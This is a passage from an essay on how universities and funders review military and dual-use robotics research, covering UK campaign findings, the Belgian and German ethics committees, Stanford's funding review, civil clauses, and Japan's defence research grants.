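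In one of the 17 projects rated higher-risk, the Alan Turing Institute and Southampton were developing software to let people direct a swarm of up to 100 robots with little supervision. The project's website presented this as a tool for disaster response, but the only specified use cases came from the French defence company Thales and concerned drones.

Griffiths and colleagues' criteria for a higher rating refer to military funding, but they record this project's funding as unknown. The criteria also treat swarming as a military tactic, which could describe nearly any swarm research. The rating therefore seems to rest largely on their listing of Thales as a partner. Thales's involvement is a reasonable warning sign, since the company has developed swarming technology and could use the results, but it doesn't show that Thales put the software in a weapon.

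The total of 65 should be treated with even more caution. The campaign wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its own authors decided which projects were relevant and rated them. They used only public information, which was often thin, so they may have misjudged some projects and missed others. They acknowledged that the list was incomplete and offered to reconsider ratings if given more details. They also chose the institutions for their expertise and military links, so the total can't be used to estimate how common such work is at British universities in general. Much of robotics would also count as medium risk if software for self-driving vehicles does.

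The finding about ethics policies is firmer because it depends on what the documents contain and very little on the campaign's judgement, but it doesn't prove that nobody considers military uses. Southampton said it had no plans for a specific policy on weapons but reviewed any proposals in that general area. Some universities have specialised committees for military or dual-use work. Cranfield sends research to the Ministry of Defence's ethics committee where appropriate, though that committee also exists mainly to protect participants.

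### What the universities replied

Several universities objected to the campaign's suggestions. Southampton said it had "consistently, and without exception" refused to design or develop weapons, and had never received money to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms" and pointed to humanitarian uses of its swarm research. Two engineering departments at Strathclyde said none of their work directly or indirectly involved making autonomous weapons or their components. Manchester said that, to the best of its knowledge, the same was true of its research programmes.

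These denials don't necessarily contradict the campaign's findings. A university that writes a swarm algorithm hasn't manufactured a weapon, and it may have no military purpose. But the campaign's complaint was that none of these four universities had adequate controls over what partners or later buyers did with the work, and a statement of good intentions does little to answer that.

UCL was the only one of the 13 institutions that had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, yet the campaign found at least two UCL projects with defence partners that might contribute to such weapons. After pressure from its student council, Edinburgh said it intended to adopt a university-wide policy on autonomous weapons. Its College of Science and Engineering described most of its research as "application agnostic" or explicitly benign, but accepted that people could misuse it.

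Without a policy, the decision falls to individual researchers, who may be badly placed to make it. Some UCL researchers in relevant fields told the campaign they didn't understand autonomous weapons well and referred it to others. A Cambridge roboticist did not actively support such weapons but would consider working with organisations connected to them if that kept the research funded.

In October 2022 the campaign wrote to the heads of the 13 institutions to suggest safeguards, such as publishing more about funding and training people to assess dual-use projects. By June 2023 it had received few replies, according to Edwards (2023), who represented an affiliated group, Scientists for Global Responsibility. Edwards wrote that student campaigns had either received no response or been referred to existing ethical frameworks.

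Oxford has since reconsidered how it reviews AI research in general. Its central ethics committee began the process in 2023 and held a half-day workshop with researchers and committee members in March 2024. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), written by workshop participants, reports general agreement that the existing system was a good basis but needed to become more flexible. Participants recommended a panel of AI specialists, training for committee members, a register of AI studies, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change. The committee has started on several of these, including the panel and the register.

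This is progress on expertise and timing, but what triggers a review is still a problem. A register would help with weapons-related work only if it included projects that have no participants. None of the workshop's seven recommendations deals with military use, perhaps because the university organised the workshop with a network for AI in health and care. Workshop participants discussed wider effects on society, but Kerasidou and colleagues found that these were "less easily actioned" and suggested that funders and other bodies might be better placed to assess them. They also note that the EU's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research, so a European university can't rely on it to fill the gap.

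### The case against wider review

Some people at the Oxford workshop were more worried that committees would review too much, treating every project that used AI as high-risk and causing needless delay. Giving committees responsibility for military uses as well could make this worse.

The Ada Lovelace Institute cites cases in which researchers abandoned projects because ethics review took too long. It also cites a survey of research on American review boards, which found that boards made very different decisions about similar studies. A committee that also had to consider weapons would have less time for participants, who still need its protection.

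A short screening form would avoid most of this extra work. Suppose an engineering faculty starts 500 projects a year and a full review takes ten hours of reviewers' time. Reviewing every project would take 5,000 hours. If researchers filled in a ten-minute form for each project and one project in twenty went on to full review, the total would be about 330 hours. People who know about robotics and security could do the full reviews, leaving the existing committee free to look after participants.

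Academic freedom is a more serious objection. Many academics told the Ada Lovelace Institute that their institutions declared no areas of research off limits, for fear of infringing academic openness. A committee that could refuse work because of its distant uses might block a theory paper on reinforcement learning because its members disliked the army. Even if it never did, researchers might avoid subjects they expected it to dislike.

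But universities already make such judgements. Cambridge has a committee that considers whether donations and other external support are acceptable on ethical or reputational grounds, but the campaign found no public record of the research the committee had discussed or how it applied its criteria. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect researchers more than private decisions about reputation. A review can also end in advice or conditions rather than refusal. Academic freedom is a much better defence of a theory paper than of a contract to fit a vehicle detector to a munition.

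Reviewers would often have to guess about distant uses, as critics say, but some projects require much less guesswork. Anyone who asked about the Turing swarm project would have learned that a defence company had supplied its drone use cases.

An ethics review form could therefore include questions about facts that researchers know, which are easier to answer than the question of whether anyone might misuse the research. Does a defence ministry or arms company pay for the work, supply equipment or take part? Will the project produce tested code that others can install? Could that code guide a cheap drone to a target without satellite signals or a radio link?

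Some weapons-related projects would still pass review. A researcher with no military partner might answer every question truthfully and then release a component that armies adopt a year later, as Ukrainian drone makers did with Betaflight. To catch more of these cases, the university would have to repeat its questions whenever a new partner joined and before the laboratory released its code.

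## University committees that review military and dual-use research

Some universities have set up separate committees to review questions about military and dual-use research that ordinary ethics boards don't cover. Several of these committees are in Belgium, where published rules specify who must apply and what happens if an application is rejected.

### The Belgian committees

KU Leuven's committee weighs the research topic, the funder, the partners and the end user. It also evaluates work that might raise human rights problems, according to *Ethics Committee on Dual Use, Military use & Misuse of Research*, a page from the university's hospital, UZ Leuven. KU Leuven's *Research Security, Dual Use Research and Human Rights* describes a move towards one policy for all of these risks. Research security means protecting research from espionage, foreign interference and unwanted military use.

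A project can raise concerns on one factor even if it looks harmless on another. Hasselt University's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security* gives an example close to the traffic laboratory discussed earlier, in which researchers are developing AI to manage traffic and one of their partners is a university outside the EU with a defence laboratory on its site. The topic is innocent, but the partner could easily pass the work on, so the committee looks at who will have access to the source code, data and results.

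Hasselt groups its questions under nearly the same four headings as KU Leuven, and a single "yes" means the project needs review. Projects with military funding or a military partner always need review, even if they only develop a heat-resistant coating. So does work in a "critical or sensitive technology area", which probably includes most robotics. The European Commission's 2023 list of ten sensitive areas includes AI, sensors, and robotics and autonomous systems, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024). If Hasselt interprets the phrase the same way, a group with no military connections would have to apply for review before building a vehicle detector.

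An applicant at Hasselt University submits an outline of the project, its partners and its funding. If an initial screening finds that the project is within the committee's scope, it gets a full review, which takes at least four weeks. The university's senior managers then consider the committee's advice and can approve the project, approve it with compulsory safeguards, or stop it in its current form. The committee has one member from each of ten faculties and schools, but it may still need outside specialists for weapons questions.

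At the Free University of Brussels (VUB), a committee on dual technologies, military research and misuse evaluates all work with military or defence partners or funding, along with civilian research at risk of misuse. VUB's *Ethical Committees* warns that the university will not sign a project's contracts or related documents if the researchers disregard the committee's advice. This is a strong sanction against a project that depends on a partner's money or equipment. However, the warning appears in the procedure for international collaborations, so it may not cover a contract with a Belgian arms company. It also has little force against a doctoral student who writes code alone and needs no contract.

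The University of Antwerp founded its committee in May 2023 to deal with military use, misuse, human rights and foreign interference. Researchers must report all work in which a defence body is directly or indirectly involved as client, funder, partner or end user. The university's *Defence-related research* adds that such work must have potential civilian applications, and that a project under review may start only after the committee gives a positive opinion.

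The University of Antwerp's *Application form for ethical clearance* requires applicants to state whether any defence companies or authorities are involved, whether the project uses anything on the European military or dual-use lists, and whether someone could adapt a civilian design for military purposes. It also covers sanctions and partners accused of human rights violations. Applicants then describe the risks in their own words and explain how they will address them. The supervisor signs a declaration accepting responsibility for monitoring the research, reporting unforeseen circumstances and stopping the work if necessary.

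A single form means researchers don't have to work out which office handles which risk, and it lets reviewers consider the risks together. A drone project with a partner in an authoritarian state might look acceptable to an export-control office that checks only the hardware, and to a human rights office that knows nothing about drones. The university still relies heavily on the supervisor after approval, because the form doesn't provide for anyone else to check how the project develops.

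Some projects also reach these committees because a funder requires it. FWO, the main public research funder in Flanders, makes applicants complete an ethics checklist. Applicants who answer "yes" to certain questions must get approval from the appropriate committee before they start. The checklist guidelines cover misuse and dual use. Under these guidelines, new risks that arise during a project may require further approval.

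### Looser rules and more cases

The Belgian rules have recently become more permissive. Belga News Agency's *Flemish universities loosen restrictions on military research* reports that KU Leuven and VUB had adopted new guidelines and that Antwerp was expected to follow, while Ghent and Hasselt had no concrete plans to change theirs. The guidelines differ slightly, but they all make approval more likely when a domestic government funds the research. They rule out projects with universities in countries such as Iran and Russia, and set a higher threshold for approving work close to a specific application.

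VUB's rector said the university would take responsibility for research that served democracy and the rule of law, but that purely military research would not become the norm. University officials told reporters they were already seeing more defence-related proposals. The committees will therefore probably review and approve more defence-related research.

The Flemish government has also changed its policy on defence research. A directive known as the Muyters circular had allowed government support only for technology with civilian as well as military uses. The Brussels Times' *Flanders' military investments to be overseen by ethical committee* reports that the government's defence plan abolished the circular. The public investment company PMV will instead consult an independent ethics committee about mainly military technologies, and may not fund weapon systems that violate international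 law.

Antwerp still requires research to have a possible civilian use, and Hasselt asks militarily funded researchers to show a clear and substantial civilian use. These requirements exclude work on a warhead, but very little robotics research. *Defence Research in European Universities*, a position paper from LERU, a group of research universities, notes that research has become harder to classify as definitely civil or military. A committee therefore needs to know whether anyone plans to use the results for civilian purposes.

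### Germany's advisory committees

German universities have far more of these committees, but the committees have less power. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, have promoted them since 2014. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 122, which advise more than 300 institutions on "security-relevant research". This is work that someone could misuse to harm people, their freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and do significant damage.

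DFG and Leopoldina's 2026 guide for these committees, *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, defines misuse as "direct" if it requires no substantial further steps. Reviewers should consider what skills, equipment and time a misuser would need. By this test, a theory paper on reinforcement learning is clearly not of concern, while a tested navigation package for cheap drones might be. They should also consider whether comparable results are already public and what harm could follow from *not* doing the research. The guide deliberately sets no general red lines.

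The guide includes a model statute for universities, which the two organisations expanded in December 2025. It calls for a committee of at least five members from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. Researchers should apply to the committee before they start a project that may be security-relevant, or as soon as they notice a risk in one already under way. The chair makes a preliminary check within two weeks. Difficult cases go to the full committee, which hears the researchers and should normally decide within four more weeks. The committee can also open a case after a tip-off, and the university's members must then answer its questions truthfully.

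The committee's decision does not bind the researchers. If it declares a project unacceptable, they can still legally continue unless another rule prohibits the work. This follows from the view that scientists remain responsible for their own research. The vote still has some force because the university's leadership receives a copy. According to the guide, publishers and funders also increasingly ask for such votes, so researchers who ignore one may have trouble getting funding or publishing.

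German committees have also reported their caseloads, with at least 124 cases in four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, nine of which ended in entirely negative advice. That is about one case per committee in eight years. The real number is higher, since only 72 of 142 contact people answered the latest survey. But only 11 of the 59 committees at the institutions that answered reported advising on any projects in 2022 and 2023.

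Those 11 committees handled at least 30 projects, including six in engineering and two in computer science. They cleared at least seven without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two. Processing took between a week and three months.

Some decisions depended more on partners and contracts than on the science. One committee rejected an energy project because it considered the project an arms collaboration. Another advised against a project because the Chinese partners were known to work with China's military. A simulation software project received partly negative advice because it involved an American and a Chinese company with close military ties. The funder's terms made a dual-use engineering project look like contract research, and the committee told the researchers to consult the university's board and the responsible federal ministry.

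A robotics group with no suspicious partner may never think to apply to its committee. On average, the contact people estimated their committee's visibility within the institution at below 50 per cent, and a quarter put it below 30 per cent. About a third of the institutions also rely on ethics committees that mainly handle other research, and such committees' application forms still focus on the welfare of test subjects. An exception is the informatics department at the University of Hamburg, whose form includes questions on both general misuse and military use. The Technical University of Darmstadt checks projects against its civil clause, a commitment to research for civilian purposes.

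Salloch, in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity. The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, had recommended national legislation, whereas the DFG and the Leopoldina chose to rely on scientists' self-control. Robotics software is harder to legislate for than dangerous pathogens, but a law or university rule could require researchers to submit projects for ethics review without giving the committee a veto. This would address the problem of projects that never reach a committee.

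### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University requires researchers to complete an ethics review before they receive money from participating grant programmes. Applicants submit a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. After the programme judges scientific merit, an interdisciplinary panel reads the statements and can ask for changes, sometimes more than once, before making a recommendation to the programme.

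This gives the panel influence when the researchers have a detailed plan but have not yet hired staff or signed agreements that rely on the grant, so they can still change a partner or a method fairly easily. The panel can also consider the harms to society that American ethics boards are supposed to leave out of their risk assessments. However, projects with other funding, including research that a company pays for directly, can avoid the review unless the university extends the requirement to them.

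Stanford evaluated the first year of the process, which it ran with an AI grant programme. According to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), 58 per cent of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects. The researchers also wanted more help thinking through the ethical questions.

Those results are encouraging, since academics don't usually welcome new administrative requirements. But "influenced" could mean anything from adding a paragraph to finding a new partner, and the researchers were judging a process that controlled their funding. The review covers social harm in general, so the 58 per cent figure doesn't show how often the review changed anything about military use.

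### A swarm planner before the committee

A hypothetical project shows what a committee would have to decide. A robotics group wants to write a planner that lets twenty drones search a mountain valley for missing walkers. The planner divides the valley among the drones and sends the nearest ones to anything that looks like a person. Its main new feature is that the search continues when half the drones lose radio contact, as they often would among mountains. The budget is €600,000. A public funder would pay two thirds and a defence company would pay the rest and supply the drones. The draft contract gives the company the source code, the right to use the planner in any product and a veto over publication.

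The committee should ask what the project adds to software that anyone can already download. Methods for dividing up an area are common, so publishing another would change little. A method for coping with lost radio contact is more valuable to an army, because it would also help a swarm search under jamming. The function that sends drones towards a detected person also needs attention, since armed drones could use it to converge on a target. Most of this is a modest concern while the planner runs only in simulation, but it becomes a greater one in the third year, when the group plans to test the code on a popular flight controller.

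The public money raises no particular problem. The company's €200,000 matters more because it comes with a veto, which would let the company keep the results for its own products and suppress unfavourable findings. A committee could accept the money and reject the veto. If the company then withdrew, that would suggest the veto was one of its reasons for taking part.

Suppose a research group's corporate partner makes reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions. The company could use the group's planning software in its own munitions, though this doesn't prove that it wants to. The committee should therefore ask which division is paying, who will see the code and whether the company already has a weapons project that needs it. It should also ask why the group needs this partner, since a group that only needs twenty drones could buy them from a civilian supplier.

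**End user.** A mountain rescue service's agreement to test the planner would be good evidence of a civilian purpose. If nobody has spoken to a rescue service and the company's staff are writing the test scenarios, little besides the project's description supports the rescue purpose. The Alan Turing Institute's swarm project, whose use cases came from Thales, had this weakness.

At Antwerp, the group would have to declare the company and wait for a positive opinion. At Hasselt, the project would probably need review because of its technology alone. A German committee applying the model statute could advise against it, but the group could still go ahead if the university didn't intervene. Stanford's panel would see the project only if the money came through a participating programme.

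With a rescue service on board, a reasonable committee would probably approve the project with conditions. Some of these would still work after the group published its code, and others would not:

| Condition | What the university can do before release | What remains after the code is public |
|---|---|---|
| The company may not use the planner in weapons | Write the ban into the contract, with a right to inspect | It can still act against the company if it discovers a breach, but the ban doesn't bind anyone else |
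| The company may delay a paper by 60 days but not block it | Refuse to sign a contract that contains a veto | The condition has served its purpose |
| A rescue service writes the test scenarios | Check that the service has agreed and taken part | Rescuers have a better tool, and so does everyone else |
| The group publishes the method but holds back flight-tested code | Keep the code on restricted servers until a further review | It cannot recall copies |
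| The group returns to the committee before field tests, a new partnership or a release | Withhold a signature or the next payment | It can control only later versions |

The ban on weapons use is one of the hardest conditions to enforce, though it looks like the most important. The university couldn't tell which planner a munition runs by looking at it, so it would need the right to inspect the company's software and someone who could recognise the planner after the company's engineers had rewritten parts of it. Even then, the ban would cover only this company. A competitor could download the public version, or read the paper and write its own.

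Holding back the tested code is easier to enforce because the university controls it until release, but rescue services elsewhere would have to ask for the software, and other researchers would find it harder to check the results. The German guide allows restrictions like this, but complete secrecy only as a last resort. The group could publish the simulation code so that others could test its main claims, and give the flight version to rescue services on request.

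A committee could also ask for a change to the planner itself, such as having the software alert a human rescuer to a possible sighting instead of sending several drones towards it. The public version would include this change, so anyone who wanted the missing function would have to write it. A competent drone engineer might do that in a few days, so the change would mainly hinder less skilled users. It might also delay the rescue of an injured walker, and the committee would have to decide whether such a small obstacle justified that delay.

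### Who should make the decision

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that ethics committees should assess these risks. Because AI is difficult to govern once it is in use, Brenneis reasons that measures have to come while the research is still under way. Checklists, pre-registration and self-governance by scientists can help, but Brenneis considers ethics committees crucial because they can evaluate a project within the research process. They would need a review designed for AI, and could learn from existing medical ethics committees.

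The swarm planner example supports the point about timing, because most of the useful conditions only work if the committee decides before the group signs the contract or releases the code. The comparison with medicine is less exact. Unlike a medical committee, which can identify the participants it protects, a dual-use committee has to protect unknown people from someone it has never met, and stopping the study may not prevent the harm.

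Kolstoe (2021), in *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, takes the opposite view, that ethics committees should not make these judgements. By the time a committee receives a detailed plan, funders and institutions have usually decided that the research is worth doing. Kolstoe thinks that funders, institutions, professional societies and ultimately society as a whole should decide which research should happen. In this view, a university with a non-military mission should stop military projects before they reach its ethics committee, while a defence laboratory should tell its committee to expect them.

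Kolstoe compares an ethics committee to a journal's peer reviewers, who advise an editor but don't decide what to publish. The committee's independence would suffer if it also had to set the institution's research policy. Its members should watch for and report dual-use problems, but they should never be the only gatekeepers.

This is a good argument against handing the whole problem to a board set up to protect participants. It is weaker against the Belgian model, which already follows some of Kolstoe's advice. Hasselt has a separate committee for these questions and leaves the final decision to senior managers. Earlier decisions can also miss important details. A funder may sensibly decide to support rescue robotics without ever seeing a contract that gives a munitions maker the source code, so someone still has to read that contract.

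Researchers know the work best, but Lev and Keren (2025) argue in *Addressing the risks of dual use research* that scientists are prone to mistakes when they weigh the benefits and risks of their own research, because of biases and gaps in their knowledge. Lev and Keren don't think a rule of precaution solves this, since it gives scientists little guidance. They would divide the responsibility between scientists and others who can assess the research more completely and with less bias.

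Committees often pass part of the review back to the researchers. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* points out that a committee that demands a plan for reducing misuse shifts some of its responsibility onto them. Antwerp's form does this by asking supervisors to describe the risks and then monitor them. The practice can be defended on the grounds that researchers are the best source of information available to most committees, and that they at least have to try to take responsibility. But a supervisor who wants the grant has a reason to describe the risks as manageable, so the committee still has to check the answers.

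A sensible division of work would have the robotics group supply the facts about its code and partners, the committee judge the risk and propose conditions, and the university's managers enforce them. Supporters of committee review and supporters of shared responsibility can probably agree on this much. Brenneis and Lev both co-wrote, with Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, the *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*, which is meant for the German committees.

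### A standard for the whole profession

If each university makes its own rules, a company whose terms Hasselt rejects can take the swarm project to a university that reviews research less strictly. Roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab wanted their profession to work out a common position. In May 2021 they held a one-day symposium with Perry World House, the university's global policy centre, which brought together people from robotics, law, history, medical ethics, philosophy and other fields.

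In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) describe plans for a second meeting at a major robotics conference in Philadelphia in May 2022, where working groups would start to draft ethical guidelines for designers. They wanted the robotics society of the IEEE, the leading international body for electrical engineers, to debate and adopt a position. The groups would also give technical advice, including on meaningful human control, to the people negotiating rules on the use of autonomous weapons.

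Supporters of discipline-wide guidelines for robotics thought that a shared position would carry more weight than open letters from prominent individuals. Guidelines could also help a university committee, which might otherwise have to invent its own standard for reviewing a project such as a swarm planner. But roboticists disagree about military work, and a text that all of them could accept might be too general to decide a difficult case. Someone would also have to apply the guidelines to particular projects, so they could support local review but not replace it.

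### Whether review changes projects

There is reasonable evidence that review changes some plans. More than half of Stanford's researchers said it had influenced theirs, and German committees attached conditions to at least 11 of the 30 projects they reported for 2022 and 2023. Some of the conditions were substantial, with committees telling biologists to bring risky results back to them before publication, to work at a higher safety level than the authorities required, or to avoid creating new variants of a pathogen.

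The German survey records what committees recommended but not what happened afterwards, so it is much harder to tell whether researchers followed the advice. The Belgian universities' public pages explain their procedures, and Hasselt's gives sample cases, but they don't include counts of projects approved, changed or refused. Without those counts, an outsider can't tell a committee that negotiates better contracts from one that approves nearly everything.

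Refusals alone would be a poor measure of a committee's effectiveness, because a committee that never refuses a project may be weak or may have persuaded researchers to drop bad partners before applying. A useful annual report would give the number of projects reviewed, the changes the committee made, and whether anyone checked its conditions a year later. It could leave out names and technical details, as the German model statute already allows in committees' annual reports to their university, the DFG and the Leopoldina.

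A funder could also test the effect of review directly. If it awarded 200 robotics grants a year, it could randomly choose half of them for review in the first year, before extending review to all of them. Independent readers who didn't know which projects had been reviewed could then compare the two groups' contracts, partners and release plans. This would show whether review changed more than the wording of the applications. Learning whether it kept any software out of weapons would take much longer, and would depend on companies and armies disclosing what they use.

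## Military funding and whether universities should refuse it

A committee that reviews defence contracts one at a time can remove a veto clause or reject a bad partner. Some universities have instead refused all military work, usually out of concern for the people the weapons may harm. A more recent argument holds that autonomous weapons also endanger AI research itself, even if they never kill a civilian whom a soldier would have spared.

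### The threat to open research

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, start from an assumption that favours the armed forces, namely that the weapons follow basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. The part of their argument that concerns research runs roughly like this:

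1. Autonomous weapons will become central to national defence, possibly within five to ten years.
2. Machine learning and robotics will then be critical defence technologies.
3. Governments that are ahead will try to stay ahead by restricting publication, exports and foreign researchers, and they will recruit civilian researchers for weapons projects.
4. The restrictions will harm research without stopping the weapons from spreading.

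The fourth step has the best support. Most of the software is already public, and the hardware is modest. Shield AI's V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms, needs a computer that can perform about 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit on chips at the time was 4,800 trillion, so a ban on selling the fastest chips abroad would not affect a drone like this one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that good military training data are scarcer than code or chips, and that governments would do better to guard those data and the finished models.

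Some of the third step had already happened by 2024. The United States had barred some Chinese researchers from entering and blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. An estimated 48 Chinese universities were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles by 2021. But governments also limit visas and chip sales because of espionage and economic rivalry, so it is hard to say how much autonomous weapons had to do with these restrictions and this recruitment.

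Censorship of machine-learning papers is still a prediction, based on an analogy with nuclear physicists, whose governments restricted their travel and blocked some of their publications. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then founded China's rocket programme. His case is a good warning that expelling people can spread knowledge faster, though one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

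### Scrutinising an army like a company

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that universities treat military funding as many already treat industry funding. These universities train researchers in the ethics of industry funding and have administrators oversee it, because a sponsor can bias the results or damage the university's reputation. Military funding gets less of both. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the change would be simple and would prevent the most questionable weapons projects.

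The comparison with drug company funding works well for some problems. With either sponsor, an administrator can ask who chose the topic, who sees drafts before publication and who owns the code. The comparison works less well for the main worry about weapons, which is how the research will be used. A drug company may want a trial to make its drug look good, whereas an army that buys a vehicle detector usually wants to know whether it works. Rules against bias protect the accuracy of findings, and an accurate paper on finding rocket launchers from the air could easily comply with them. The university would also have to decide which uses it is willing to support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they ask for clear rules on which military projects are acceptable.

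Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't ask universities to refuse military money. Armies have long paid for academic work that has little to do with combat or helps them only diffusely, and the paper doesn't treat this funding as a major threat to academic freedom. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are concerned about projects that lead directly and quickly to deadlier weapons. They also doubt that many countries are in a position to keep military and civilian research apart, calling this "morally admirable, but a significant luxury".

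### German civil clauses

A civil clause is a university rule that separates research from military work. The University of Bremen adopted the best-known early civil clause in 1986, when its academic senate rejected all research with a military use or aim and called on the university's members to refuse topics and funds that could serve armament. The Technical University of Darmstadt later adopted a clause committing it to peaceful goals and civilian purposes.

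The difference between "could serve" and "purposes" matters a great deal in robotics. Almost any vehicle detector could serve an army, so Bremen's wording, read strictly, would rule out much of computer vision. A purpose test would allow a detector for traffic lights but not the same detector for a munitions company. This test is much easier to apply, but a researcher can satisfy it by stating a civilian purpose on the form.

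There is little good evidence on how much work civil clauses have stopped. Refusals are hard to count because a professor who knows the rule will probably not apply for the contract. The clauses bind only the university and its members, so an arms company can still read their papers, download their code or hire their graduates.

Germany's states have treated these clauses differently. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a commitment to peaceful aims into its higher education law in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019, leaving the choice to each university. Bavaria went further in July 2024 with a law to promote the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The law forbids universities to restrict research to civilian uses and allows results to be used for military purposes too. It also provided that universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so whenever the science ministry, at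 the Bundeswehr's request, found this necessary for national security.

According to GEW Bayern's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law. In March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down compulsory cooperation with the Bundeswehr but left the general instruction to cooperate in place. The court held that only the federal parliament may legislate on defence and that the compulsory provision therefore also violated academic freedom, according to its *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*.

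The ban on civil clauses also survived, because the court found this part of the complaint inadmissible. If the ban infringes anything, the court said, it is the universities' right to govern themselves. An ordinary citizen can't invoke that right, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. A Bavarian university could presumably still bring that case. Some coverage read the ruling more broadly. Stemmler (2026), in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, a report for the left-wing daily Junge Welt, took it to mean that the government may forbid the clauses.

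According to the court, the ban means that a university can't stop the owner of an invention from putting it to military use, but it doesn't let the military use anyone's results without permission. On this reading, the ban gives individual researchers more freedom. That is true for an engineer who wants to work with the Bundeswehr, but it doesn't account for colleagues who want to belong to an institution that doesn't do such work and can no longer vote for their university to be one.

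### Japan's three statements

Japanese scientists refused military research collectively, through the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers. In 1950 the council declared that it would never engage in research for war, out of remorse for scientists' earlier cooperation with the war effort. It renewed the vow in 1967, after it emerged that the US military had helped fund a conference of the Physical Society of Japan (The Japan Times, 2017).

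The Defence Ministry tested that position in 2015, when it began to fund basic research at universities and elsewhere. The budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥11 billion in the third, according to the procurement agency's guide for applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026). The Science Council of Japan affirmed both earlier vows in its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017). Because the ministry picked projects for their likely value to future defence equipment, and its own officials rather than outside experts managed the research, the council feared that the government would steer the work and keep parts of it confidential.

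The 2017 statement asked each university to review the aims, methods and applications of any proposal with a possible military use, but it did not tell universities to refuse the grants. It also asked academic societies to write guidelines and called for more civilian funding.

According to *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021), the ministry guarantees that it will not restrict publication, give researchers secret information, classify their results or let its programme officers intervene in the research. These guarantees address concerns about secrecy, but not the objection that military funding steers research. The ministry still chooses the topics, so a robotics group could publish all its code and still spend five years on a problem that the military selected. The ministry's draft list of themes for 2026, *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案*, includes artificial intelligence, the control of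 several uncrewed vehicles at once, and navigation that doesn't depend on outside systems.

For years the scheme drew only about 100 applications annually. The number then climbed quickly:

| Fiscal year | All applications | From universities and similar institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 203 | about 40 |
| 2025 | 340 | 123 |
| 2026 | 560 | 291 |

The figure of about 40 is an estimate based on defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi's remark that university applications had risen roughly sevenfold in two years. He also said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed, according to J-CAST News's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎* (2026). The ministry accepted 47 projects in 2026. Universities lead 30 of them, and 11 universities, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio, won funding for the first time, according to a Kyodo report carried in Sputnik's *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026).

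Some of this seems to reflect interest in medical research and a need for money rather than enthusiasm for weapons. In 2026 the ministry added medicine to its themes, including the treatment of injuries and post-traumatic stress, and it accepted more medical projects than any other kind. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure as well as to an unstable world, and reports experts' warnings against giving up academic freedom. A single grant can be worth up to ¥2 billion, which is hard for a poor department to turn down on principle.

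Some universities that might once have avoided the scheme now screen applications to it. In its notice for the 2026 call, *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)*, Nagoya tells anyone who plans to lead or collaborate on a project to contact its research-safety office about three weeks ahead. This is at least a step towards the review that the council asked for in 2017, although advance notice doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask what the research is for.

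The council has been under political pressure. In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of its 105 nominees. Critics such as the think tank JFSS, in *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*, accuse the council of a double standard on military research. On 1 October 2026 it changed from a state body to a special corporation, and its new president, Kazuto Kato, promised to protect its independence, according to Shimbun Akahata's *学術会議が法人に* (2026). Its position may also have softened. The scholar Misato Matsuoka, cited in Mulko's *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования* (2026), thinks the council has taken a more balanced line on dual-use technology since 2022.

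The next dispute will probably be about work much closer to weapons. The ministry plans a scheme from fiscal 2027 that would commission universities to do research for weapons development, according to Shimbun Akahata's *武器開発研究 大学に委託* (2026). Akahata is the Communist Party's newspaper and opposes the plan. If the scheme goes ahead, a university would first need to check whether the ministry's guarantees on publication and secrecy still apply, since they were given for basic research.

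### The European Union's civilian research money

The EU in effect has its own civil clause. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only projects with an exclusive focus on civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. As at Darmstadt, eligibility depends on the purpose of the research. A project may include a military partner, and may develop technology that soldiers could also use, as long as the research aims at civilian uses. The swarm planner for mountain rescue could qualify, but not if its test scenarios involved searching for enemy troops.

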